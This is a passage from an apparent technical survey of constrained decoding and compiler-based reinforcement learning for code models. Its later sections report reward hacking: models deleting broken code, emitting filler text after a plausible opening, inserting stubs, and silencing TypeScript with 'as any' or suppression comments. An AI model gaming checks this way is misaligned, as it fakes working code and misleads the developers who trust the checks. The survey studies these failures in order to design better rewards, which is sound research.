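  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The compiler rejects this text because its brackets are still open. Closing them automatically would cause a type error, because `parseInt` takes a string and `num` is a number. The unfinished text can still become valid, though. The table lists five ways to continue it.

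| Next text | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `;` | Syntax error, because a bracket is open |
| `ber` | Turns `num` into `number`, which is not a declared name |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | Valid |

Without constraints, CodeLlama wrote `, 10)`. A grammar check alone would have blocked only the semicolon. With the completion engine, the model wrote `.toString()`.

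The engine runs inside the sampling loop and tests each token after the model draws it. Replacing a blocked token doesn't require running the model again.

### How the engine tracks names and types

The engine is an automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records which piece of syntax is being written and which names the program has declared, with their types. After the second line of `is_int`, these names include `text: string` and `num: number`. Inside the parentheses of `parseInt`, the state also records that the finished argument must be a string. The automaton can be in several states at once, because `num` might be a complete name or the start of a longer one.

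What makes this a *prefix automaton* is that every state it can reach has a path to an accepting state, which stands for a finished, valid program. If γ(I, s) is the set of states that the automaton can reach from its initial states I by reading s, then

s can be completed if γ(I, s) ≠ ∅

and the engine only has to check whether any state is still live.

The automaton also records whether every route through a function ends in a `return`. DeepSeek Coder 33B, asked for a function that finds the largest divisor of a number, wrote a loop with a `return` inside it and would then have closed the function. The compiler rejects such a function because the loop might finish without returning anything. The engine blocked the closing brace, and the model added `return 1`.

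### Searching for a legal continuation

Expressions are the hard part because their types can change as more text is added. When the automaton has read `parseInt(num`, for example, the argument has the wrong type, and the engine must determine whether more text could give it the right one.

The engine first lists the types that the expression could have if no further operation followed. If the program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, the partial name `x` could end up with either type. The engine then searches a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is an operation that turns one type into another. From `number`, reading the member `toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, the goal type, so the engine allows the full stop that begins `.toString()`.

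The graph is infinite. Every function has a member `valueOf`, which is itself a function, so the search could keep building more complicated function types forever. The engine therefore skips any type that is more complex than both the start and the goal, unless it contains a basic type that the search hasn't reached yet. This guarantees that the search stops, but the engine will sometimes block a valid program. In the terms defined earlier for prefix filters, the engine is complete but not sound. Mündler and colleagues use the two words the other way round.

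### Fewer errors, and slightly more correct programs

The tests used TypeScript versions of HumanEval (159 tasks, four samples each) and MBPP (384 tasks, one sample each). Six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote functions from descriptions (synthesis), converted Python functions to TypeScript (translation), and tried to fix programs that had failed to compile, given the error message (repair).

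The engine covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues estimated what an engine for the whole language would achieve. They kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints, and used constraints only to regenerate the ones that did not compile.

Enforcing the type rules reduced compile errors in synthesis and translation by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9%. Pass@1 rose by 3.5% in synthesis, 5.0% in translation and 37.0% in repair. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 42% counts as 5%.

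In HumanEval synthesis, Gemma 2 27B's compile errors fell by 87%, from 15 to 2, while pass@1 rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. The gain was bound to be small because 621 of the model's 636 programs already compiled. Even if all 15 failures had become correct, pass@1 would have reached only 71.9%.

Weaker models have more to gain from type enforcement, but most of the programs that compile only because of it are still wrong. The table combines synthesis results from both benchmarks, with 1,020 programs per model.

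| Model | Compile errors | With constraints | Programs rescued | Rescued and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 | 71 | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 23 | 52 | 19 (37%) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 166 | 69 | 97 | 28 (29%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 58 | 24 | 34 | 21 (62%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 9 | 26 | 17 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 | 15 | 21 | 15 (71%) |

Mündler and colleagues report the last column for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B. The other counts follow from their pass rates, since programs that already compiled did not change. Of the Gemma 2 2B programs that compiled without type enforcement, 40% were correct, compared with 15% of those that needed it to compile. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures are 72% and 65%. A strong model often makes type errors in otherwise correct programs, while a weak model tends to make them in programs that were wrong anyway.

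Repair improved most because every task began with a program that didn't compile and the models rarely succeeded without type constraints. On HumanEval, the constraints raised Gemma 2 2B's share of correct repairs from 11.6% to 20.9%.

These gains are hard to interpret, partly because a regenerated program is a second attempt, and Mündler and colleagues do not compare it with a second attempt without constraints. On HumanEval, 84% of Gemma 2 2B's programs compiled the first time. If its failures were spread evenly over the tasks, trying again without constraints would remove 84% of the errors, whereas constraints removed 57%. Failures cluster on hard tasks, so an unconstrained retry would remove less than 84%, but it could still do about as well as a constrained one.

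The other is that some of the rescued programs would have run correctly anyway. The paper prints three pairs of programs from before and after constraining, and in two of them the rejected version would have computed the right answer once a build tool had stripped out its types. One is the divisor function, whose loop always finds a divisor for any whole number above 1. Part of the gain therefore depends on the rule that a program must compile to count as correct.

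### Slower generation and programs that never end

Constraints raised the median time per task by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, with an engine written in unoptimised Python. The overhead is this low because the engine seldom rejects a token. With Gemma 2 2B, it accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time. Earlier systems tested every token in the vocabulary at every step. When Mündler and colleagues tried that with their engine, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

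Most of the remaining compile errors came from programs the model never finished. In one task, CodeLlama started to call `.sort` on a number. The engine blocked this, so the model wrote `.toString()` instead and then added `.slice`, `.split`, `.reverse` and `.join` over and over until it reached the output limit. The engine allowed each of these calls because they were all legal.

### Blocking tokens is not the same as redrawing programs

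Even a perfect completion engine changes which valid programs a model writes. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list `xs`. The model starts with `xs.` 80% of the time and with `Math.` 20% of the time. After `xs.`, 95% of the time it writes `max()`, a method that TypeScript lists don't have, and otherwise it writes `length`, which is valid but wrong. After `Math.`, it always writes `max(...xs)`, which is correct.

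| Method | `xs.max()` (invalid) | `xs.length` (wrong) | `Math.max(...xs)` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Rejection sampling | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Token blocking | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Rejection sampling discards `xs.max()` and leaves the other two programs in their original ratio of 1 to 5. Token blocking has to allow `xs.` because a valid continuation exists. Once the model has written `xs.`, it cannot be undone, so every program that would have ended in `max()` now ends in `length`. Both methods raise the compile rate from 24% to 100%, but only rejection sampling raises the share of correct programs. It needs an average of about four attempts per program.

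*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. If Z(u) is the total probability of the tokens that the engine allows after a prefix u, token blocking produces a valid program s with probability

P_con(s) = P(s) / ∏ Z(u)

where the product runs over all the prefixes of s at which the model chose a token. For `xs.length` this is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. A program gains more the more often the model would have gone wrong along the way, which is a poor reason to favour it.

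The distortion can be large. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a grammar with 17 valid strings, of which only `00000` starts with a zero. A model that gives every string the same probability should write `00000` once in 17 attempts on average. With token blocking, it writes `00000` half the time.

CARS, the method behind PALLA's restarts, avoids the distortion by also weighting each token by the model's chance of finishing validly after it, which CARS estimates from past rejections. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. After `xs.` the chance is 0.05, which lowers the probability of starting that way from 80% to 17%, the same as in rejection sampling. A completion engine reports only whether the chance is above zero.

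### What happens when the engine blocks valid programs

The formula also limits the harm blocking can do. Z(u) is never more than 1, so blocking never makes an allowed program less probable. If the engine allowed every correct program and the model had unlimited time, blocking could not reduce the share of correct answers.

The existing engine rejects some correct programs because it lacks support for most imports, classes, enums, user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the program. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured the effect of these gaps by applying the engine to every sample instead of only to failures. They used the same six models and drew ten samples per HumanEval task. The table gives their results at temperature 1, which Mündler and colleagues also used.

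| Model | Correct, free | Correct, constrained | Compiles, free | Compiles, constrained | Constrained runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.5% | 26.6% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.2% | 53.0% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 40.8% | 39.4% | 85.5% | 92.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 68.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 2.6% |
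| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.5% | 74.7% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 2.4% |

All six models produced fewer correct programs with the constraints, and the drop could be due to chance only for Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama. Four of the six even produced fewer programs that compiled, because so many constrained runs ended before the program was complete.

The engine would have blocked 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. In one of them, the model calls `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits. With constraints, once the model has written `is`, it can only complete the name of an existing function, so it writes `isNaN`. It then defines a helper function but never calls it, and the resulting program compiles but is wrong.

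Biagiola and colleagues also tested an engine that never blocks valid output. They used TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough to cover in full. With the engine, Gemma 2 2B got 48.1% of files exactly right, up from 31.3%. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer 80-billion-parameter model, gained nothing because it rarely made syntax errors.

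They then changed one rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign. Any TOML file can be written without that space, but Gemma's score fell to 28.6% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3-Coder-Next's runs hit a limit. Forbidding comments made no difference. A gap in an engine seems to matter more the more often the model's usual style runs into it.

These results don't contradict the gains that Mündler and colleagues found, because the two experiments measure different things. Someone with only the current engine should do as they did and generate code without constraints first, then use constraints on what fails to compile.

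### Checking syntax trees, and training on typing rules

Writing an engine like this takes a lot of work. The one for TypeScript has about 11,000 lines of code and handles syntax and types together, one character at a time. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates syntax from types. The user supplies a grammar and a set of functions, called pruners, that define the constraint on syntax trees, the structures a compiler builds from program text. ChopChop computes the set of all trees that the current prefix could still lead to, and the pruners remove those that break the constraint. If no trees remain, ChopChop blocks the token.

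If the output must be a sum of odd numbers, ChopChop blocks a plus sign after `1+2`, because that would fix 2 as one of the numbers. It allows another digit, since `1+221` is valid. The set of trees is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a structure that refers back to itself. Nagy and colleagues used the method to enforce types in a subset of TypeScript, and it produced well-typed programs more often than syntax constraints alone. ChopChop still blocks tokens one at a time, so the distortion remains.

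Another approach is to change what the model learns. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a Java example in which the task is to return the first odd number in a list. The small model CodeT5 returned an undeclared variable, `num`. Blocking that name led to a program that was well typed but still wrong, because the model assigned a low probability to the correct expression, `l.get(i)`. It had apparently not learned that Java automatically converts the list's `Integer` objects to plain numbers.

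Huang and colleagues' system, TyFlow, trains a model to output a series of decisions about which typing rule to apply next, instead of program text. Each decision fills in part of the program and sets the types that the remaining parts must have, so the finished program is well typed by construction. They report that this eliminated type errors, within the type system they implemented, and substantially increased the number of programs that passed their tests. The method requires retraining the model and writing out the language's typing rules in a suitable form.

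### How often models still fail to compile

All six models in the TypeScript experiments date from 2024 or earlier. On short functions, the better ones already wrote code that compiled about 97% of the time. More recent compile rates vary widely with the language and the task.

*PROBE* (2026) sorts programming contest problems into four levels of difficulty. The share of compile errors rose from 2% on the easiest level to 10% on the hardest for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and from 13% to 39% for Qwen2.5 14B. On the hardest problems, 42% of GPT-4.1-mini's results were wrong outputs, about four times its share of compile errors.

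The number of programs that fail to compile varies by language. Nogueira and colleagues, who used the same set of problems, counted 23,416 such programs in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data, and models often break them. In very rare languages, even strong models have trouble with form as well as meaning. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages. Of the resulting programs, 15–20% had compile errors and 35–60% ran but printed the wrong output.

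Comparing TypeScript with JavaScript, which has no type checks, gives a rough estimate of how much a type constraint could help. On the contest problems in *Multi-LCB*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 70.5% in JavaScript and 70.3% in TypeScript, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 64.6% and 58.9%. Type errors may explain much of DeepSeek-R1's gap, but a type constraint could recover almost nothing for gpt-oss-120b.

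*Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) finds that compile errors are the most common failure for every open model tested, though they tend to make up a smaller share of failures for the stronger models.

The highest recent compile-error rates for leading models come from larger tasks in Rust. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) had models translate whole C libraries into Rust, a task chosen because it often produces compile errors. They compared three conditions: no feedback, compiler error messages after each complete attempt, and those messages plus others while the model was still writing.

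| Model | No feedback: fails to compile / correct | Feedback after: fails to compile / correct | Feedback during: fails to compile / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% / 32.0% | 7.5% / 61.0% | 2.6% / 62.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 46.1% / 35.5% | 3.9% / 61.0% | 1.8% / 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% / 23.7% | 14.0% / 50.4% | 10.5% / 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% / 23.7% | 38.6% / 39.9% | 11.0% / 53.9% |
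| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85.5% / 8.3% | 36.0% / 30.3% | 35.1% / 33.3% |

Here, when more programs compiled, more were also correct. Without feedback, 66% of the programs from Opus 4.8 that compiled were correct (32.0 / 48.2). With feedback after each attempt, nearly twice as many compiled, and the share that were correct was still 66% (61.0 / 92.5). On tasks that required a recently changed library function, 51.7% of Opus 4.8's programs failed to compile, and feedback during generation reduced this to zero.

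To check unfinished code, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues close the program automatically, fill the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and run the real Rust compiler on the result. They designed the closing step never to make the compiler reject code that could still become valid. Their implementation has about 5,000 lines of code, whereas the part of the Rust compiler that a completion engine would have to reproduce has more than 600,000. They know of no constrained decoder for Rust.

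Feedback can also fix mistakes that blocking cannot. In one of their examples, a function stores a reference to the start of a message in a variable `tag`, deletes that part of the message, then tries to use `tag`, which Rust forbids. The error becomes unavoidable only when the model generates the full stop in `tag.`, so a constrained decoder would block the full stop. The right fix is to copy the text two lines earlier, but a decoder that only blocks tokens cannot go back. It also gives the model no explanation, so the model would have to continue with some other name that begins with `tag`.

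Type constraints should therefore help small open models most, since these models make many type errors and often fail to fix them when given the error message. Providers of closed models seldom give outsiders the token probabilities needed to block invalid tokens, so they would have to build in the constraint engine themselves, as some already do for the data format JSON.

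## Rewarding a model for code that compiles

Constrained decoding blocks a bad token without changing the model, so the model will attempt the same error on the next task. Reinforcement learning does change the model, and a compiler can supply the reward for any number of programs with little computation.

### How GRPO shares out credit

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task. Six of them compile, and one of those six is correct. GRPO's score for each program, called its advantage, is

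A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the program's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Consider eight programs, of which six compile and one of those six is correct. If the reward is 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, the mean reward μ is 0.75 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each program that compiles gets an advantage of 0.58, and the other two get −1.73. If the five incorrect programs that compile share a shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut five times as often as the correct solution. Rewarding only correctness would give the correct program an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38.

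When a share p of the programs in a group earns the reward, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as success becomes rarer. If only one program in eight compiles, its advantage is 2.65, even when it is an empty function. *Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem in training models to write CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. An early, weaker model often called or copied the existing implementation instead of writing a kernel. When it could not write a correct kernel, these outputs were probably the only ones in the group to earn a reward, so training reinforced them strongly. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any output that used the forbidden functions.

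As in the introduction's example, the model learns nothing from the group once all eight programs compile.

### Web apps that show a blank page

In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to build web apps with React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Each prompt asked for an app in a single file, such as a dashboard or a form. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote eight apps per prompt, and the researchers tested it on 203 prompts not used in training. An app counted as compiling if a build tool could convert it to a web page and a browser could display the page without an error.

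The full reward had four parts:

- whether the app compiled
- a score from ESLint, a linter
- a score from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that read the prompt and the code
- a score from the same model for a screenshot of the app, without the code

The first two cost almost nothing, while each of the others needs a call to a large model for every app. Yang and colleagues therefore tried training with only the compiler and the linter. The compile rate rose to about 74%, but the apps did not look any better, and many showed a blank page. Their example is a "Crop Rotation Planner", shortened here:

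```jsx
<div className="...">
  <h1 className="...">Crop Rotation Planner</h1>
  <label htmlFor="plots" className="...">Number of Plots:</label>
  <input type="number" id="plots" className="... focus:outline-none
  ...
  <button
    type you you appropriate all between all code ...
```

The model had learned to write a plausible opening, with a heading and a couple of labelled inputs, and then fill the rest with meaningless words. A strict parser should reject both the unclosed string and the stray words, so the build tool was probably more lenient than tsc. A model trained this way learns to pass the check as the researchers implemented it, even if the check has gaps.

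Adding the model that reads the code removed the blank pages. Quality improved again, and the compile rate rose to 88–94% in the main runs with the full reward. The screenshot score helped with layout and spacing, but training worked without it. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared the finished apps. It was given only the prompt and two screenshots, so apps could not win just because training had fitted them to the quirks of the model that scored them. Most results come from a single training run, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat experiment.

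The compiler was still useful in the full reward, partly because its error messages give line numbers. Ordinary GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a program. BoT-GRPO, the method the paper introduces, also penalises the tokens on a faulty line and, less heavily, those within three lines of it. With this addition, the compile rate passed 80% by step 40, compared with about step 90 for ordinary GRPO.

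### Repairs that delete the broken code

The easiest way to remove a compile error is often to delete the code that causes it. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to repair short C++ programs and measured how often it deleted the faulty code instead. A larger language model, acting as judge, read the broken program, the error and the repair, and classified the repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix.

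| Training | Repairs that compile | Genuine fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitating a larger model's repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Reward that depends on the judge | 81.9% | 70.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for compiling, 96% of the repairs that compiled did so because the model had deleted code. Anyone comparing the four models by compile rate alone would have chosen this one.

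Using the compiler as a filter would have avoided this harm. If nearly all the genuine fixes compile, then about 78% of the untrained model's repairs that compile are genuine (49.9/63.9). Training on the same compiler results reduced that share to about 1%. Training can make a rare kind of repair the usual one, whereas a filter only selects from the repairs the model already writes.

### A compile rate that rose and then fell

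*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied the same shortcut in full-sized C and C++ projects. Its tasks came from real build failures in repositories with a median of 1,339 source files. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, worked as an agent that could read and edit files, run commands and compile the project, and it had up to 50 steps to repair each failure. The study used 1,110 tasks for training and 400 for evaluation, and none of them had runnable tests.

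When the model was rewarded only for a successful build, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell. The share of repairs that were also correct stayed flat or dipped slightly. Li and colleagues explain that a genuine repair receives the same reward as commenting out the faulty line, inserting a stub (a placeholder function that does nothing useful) or returning early from a function. GRPO's comparisons within a group then favour these shortcuts.

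This explains why correctness stagnated, but it doesn't fully explain why the compile rate fell, since a shortcut that compiles should keep earning rewards. The model's edits also failed more often because the text they were meant to replace did not match the file, so the model may have been losing some of its basic skill with the tools. Shortcuts may also be less reliable in a large project, where deleting a function can break other files that call it.

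Compiler results are also less reliable for large projects. A build can fail because the machine ran out of memory or the compiler ran out of time, and a reward of zero would penalize the model for a repair that may have been fine. Li and colleagues excluded such attempts from the weight updates. They report that training often collapsed or became unstable when they disabled any one of their safeguards of this kind.

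### Partial credit and gates

Li and colleagues' remedy is a *layered reward*. A repair scores 0 if it does not compile, 0.5 if it compiles but is wrong, and 1 if it compiles and is correct. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, judges correctness by comparing the repair with the developer's own, which the researchers had trimmed to the lines needed to fix the error. The agent never sees the developer's repair.

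Under the *gated reward* in CCrepairBench, a repair earns nothing unless the judge calls it a genuine fix. A genuine fix earns 0.5, and another 0.5 if it compiles. Deleting the faulty code therefore earns nothing, even if the result compiles.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, use a *graded reward* to train models for decompilation, which means reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Test results are available here because the original program shows what each output should be. The main part of the reward has four levels:

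| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1 |
| Compiles but crashes or runs out of time | −0.6 |
| Runs but gives a wrong output | −0.3 |
| Passes all tests | +1 |

In one of their examples, a function should return the list 3, 5, 7 when given the number 3. The model's first attempt compiled and was easy to read, but it returned 3, 7, 9. A compile-only reward would have given it the full reward. Under the graded reward it earns −0.3, and the model then receives the failed test and can try again.

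The next table applies each design to the group of eight programs from the start of this section, of which two do not compile, five compile but are wrong, and one is correct. Its entries hold if every judgement is right, no program crashes, and only the main part of the graded reward applies. The last column replaces the correct program with another wrong one that compiles.

| Reward | Does not compile | Compiles but wrong | Correct | Compiles but wrong, when none are correct |
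|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-only | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Layered | −1.46 | +0.21 | +1.88 | +0.58 |
| Graded | −1.19 | +0.02 | +2.27 | +0.58 |
| Gated | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 0 |

Partial credit helps most when the group contains at least one correct program. Without one, the layered and graded rewards give the same advantages as the compile-only reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between two rewards, so earning 0.5 instead of 0 counts as much as earning 1 instead of 0. On tasks the model can't yet solve, partial credit can therefore still teach it to delete code. The gated reward avoids this, but the model learns nothing from a group with no correct program.

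Liu and colleagues' full reward includes two more terms that can distinguish between wrong programs. They measure how closely the program's structure and the way values pass between its variables match the original source code. Without these terms, a function that ignores its input and returns a constant would earn −0.3, more than a serious attempt that crashes. The terms should lower the constant function's score because it has little in common with the original.

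### How much the designs helped

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct repairs rose from 38.5% before training to 53.5% at the end. The middle level of the reward contributed little to this increase, at least late in training. To test its effect, they took a model already partly trained on the layered reward and compared continuing with that reward against switching to one that gave 1 for a correct repair and 0 for everything else. The layered reward led to 48.0% correct repairs and the simpler one to 47.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 400. The layered reward kept the compile rate higher, at 87.8% compared with 84.3%. Because both runs started from a model that had already trained on the layered reward, the experiment does not show whether partial credit matters early in training, when correct repairs are rarer.

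Scoring individual steps produced a larger gain. Kimi-K2.5 rated each step in a successful build for how much it contributed, and training gave the useful steps more weight. This raised the share of correct repairs from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0.

Sun and colleagues' gated reward made their 1.5-billion-parameter model about as good at this task as the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which produced genuine fixes 71.1% of the time. But when they lowered the reward for a genuine fix to 0.1 out of 1, only 27.6% of repairs were genuine and 33.5% compiled, both far worse than before training. This is hard to explain, because if compiling had still earned a reward only after a genuine fix, the same repairs should have earned the highest reward as before. The training may have been unstable, or the gate may have worked differently in that run.

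The graded reward has not been tested directly against a simple pass-or-fail reward. When Liu and colleagues removed the whole term for compiling, running and passing tests, the share of functions that behaved correctly on HumanEval fell from 73.2% to 61.8%. When they instead removed the term for how values pass between variables, it fell to 60.8%. These results suggest that every term helped, but they don't show whether four levels of reward work better than two.

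Even with this training, many functions that compiled were wrong. When the models worked from raw machine instructions, the share of functions that compiled exceeded the share that behaved correctly by 21.7 percentage points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 13.0 points for the 30-billion-parameter model.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge that reads code can detect when a repair deletes half the program, but it sometimes accepts a wrong repair, which then gets the same advantage as a correct one. On a task the model cannot solve, a wrong repair may be the only one in the group with the top reward.

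Li and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on 400 repairs that compiled, half of which the judge had accepted. Two annotators labelled each repair without knowing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final label in 90% of cases. Of the 200 repairs it had accepted, 24 were wrong, and 16 of the 200 it had refused were correct.

Of the 24 false accepts, 11 merely suppressed the error message and 6 used other crude workarounds, such as disabling a warning. The judge therefore most often missed a subtler version of the shortcut it was supposed to prevent. Training does not seem to have made this worse. After full training, 5 of the 50 accepted repairs in the sample were wrong, compared with 6 of 50 for the model trained without step scores, but samples this small could miss a moderate change.

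The evidence for the judge in CCrepairBench is weaker. Five experts classified 100 repairs, and Sun and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the experts' most common answer. The judge's F1 score was 0.602, and the experts scored 0.592 when compared with one another. They conclude that the judge is reliable, but judging by the scores, experts often disagree about what counts as a genuine fix. The same judge was used to give the reward and to measure the rate of genuine fixes, so some of the rise to 70.8% could come from repairs that the judge labels as genuine but a programmer would not.

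### Silencing the type checker

TypeScript makes it unusually easy to remove an error without fixing it. Here are two versions of the `mean` function from the introduction:

```ts
function mean(xs: number[]): number {
  return (xs as any).mean();
}

function mean(xs: number[]): number {
  // @ts-expect-error
  return sum(xs) / len(xs);
}
```

Lists have no `mean` method, and the second body is the one that the compiler rejected earlier. Both versions compile, but both crash when another part of the program calls them. In the first, `as any` turns off the compiler's checks on how the program uses `xs`. In the second, the comment suppresses errors on the next line. The `strict` option does not help, because it forbids `any` only where the compiler would have to assume it, not where the programmer writes it. Constrained decoding may not help either, because Mündler and colleagues' engine supports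 `as any`.

Programmers use `any` too, sometimes for good reasons. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) found `any` about once per 100 lines in 305 TypeScript projects. Projects that used it more had somewhat more code smells (signs of poor design), but the share of their changes that fixed bugs was not significantly higher.

Coding agents seem to add `any` more often than people do. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents with 269 from people, all involving TypeScript's types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more type assertions, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a given type, and more non-null assertions, which tell it that a value is not missing.

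Cursor added `any` 2.46 times as often as it removed it, and OpenAI's Codex 2.34 times as often. GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

The ninefold gap probably overstates the difference in habits. Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, and agents may have made larger changes. The agents also used two to three times as many kinds of advanced type features per pull request, most of which are harmless. The data is from 2025, so it does not cover the newest agents. The study also does not show that compile rewards cause the habit, because it did not examine how the agents had been trained. Even without such rewards, an agent that repeatedly runs the compiler and tries to clear its errors has a reason to use `any`.

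Reviewers did not reliably keep these changes out. Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's. But they rejected 42.6% of the agents' and only 2.6% of the people's, so most of the people's pull requests were still undecided. The agents' higher acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that maintainers preferred their code.

A training run could treat every new `any` or suppression comment as a compile error, much as *Kevin* gave zero reward for using forbidden functions. This would also punish legitimate uses, and older code can contain hundreds of them.

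### Marking suppressions for review

In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) accepts that some errors need suppressing and tries to make each case visible. The system uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents to add type checking to old JavaScript projects. If an agent cannot remove an error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error with a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If the agent thinks the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. If the code works but TypeScript cannot describe it, for example because the program relies on JavaScript to convert text to a number automatically, the comment gives a neutral explanation.

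If someone later fixes the bug, the compiler also reports that such a comment no longer has an error to suppress, which it does not do for a leftover `any`.

The agents must not change how the program runs, since many old projects have no tests to catch a mistake. After each edit, the system strips out the types, compares the resulting JavaScript with the original, and warns the agent if the two differ. This check rules out deleting the faulty code, the shortcut that the C++ models learned.

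Pohle ran the system on two company projects totaling 81,000 lines of code. It cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for about $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day. But the agents often cleared errors by suppressing them. They added an average of 409 suppression comments, of which Pohle judged 383 necessary. The other 26 were avoidable, for instance because an agent had suppressed the same bug everywhere it appeared instead of once at its source.

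Both projects now compile without errors, but the bugs the agents found are still there. Pohle does not report how often the agents were right about which errors were bugs, so a reviewer who reads only the marked errors could miss some bugs.

A comment that covers one line can hide problems only on that line. Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) apply this principle to warnings in Java code in *CodeCureAgent*. Their agent first decides whether a warning points to a real problem, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. They instruct it to suppress a single line where possible, because suppressing a rule for a whole class could also hide warnings about code added later.

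## Rewarding a query for running and for matching on one database

SQL has no counterpart to `any`, but a model rewarded only for queries that run could write `SELECT 1` every time. Researchers who train models to write SQL therefore reward the result as well. They run the generated query and a reference query on the same database and compare the rows returned, a check known as execution match. Unlike checking whether a query runs, this check depends on the task, because the reference query is somebody's answer to the question.

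### Three reward formulas

Let V be 1 if a query runs without error and 0 otherwise. Let M be 1 if its result matches the reference's and 0 otherwise.

Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, give one point for running and another for matching. With the weights that worked best, their full reward is

R = 3(V + M) + 2F + X + E + 2P

F is 1 if the output has the required format, and X is 1 if the query matches the reference word for word. E is the share of the reference's tables and columns that the query uses. P rewards the model for running exploratory queries on the database before it answers.

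Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, use a different weighted sum:

R = 3M + V + 2J + S + N + F

J is another language model's judgement of a query that fails to match. S measures how much the query's tables and columns overlap with those in the reference, and N measures the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words.

*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues for a much simpler reward, in which a query earns 1 if it matches, 0.1 if it only runs, and 0 otherwise.

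The query from the introduction looks for drivers with `points / starts > 10` but misses a few because of whole-number division. Yao and colleagues' reward gives it 0.1 out of 1. Under Pourreza and colleagues' formula, it gets 1 for running, 1 for format, 1 for using the right table and columns, and 0.375 for sharing 6 of 16 word pairs with the correct query. That makes about 3.4 out of 7, plus up to 2 more if the judge rates it well. Dai and colleagues' formula gives it about 7.8 out of 12 if the model tried two exploratory queries first.

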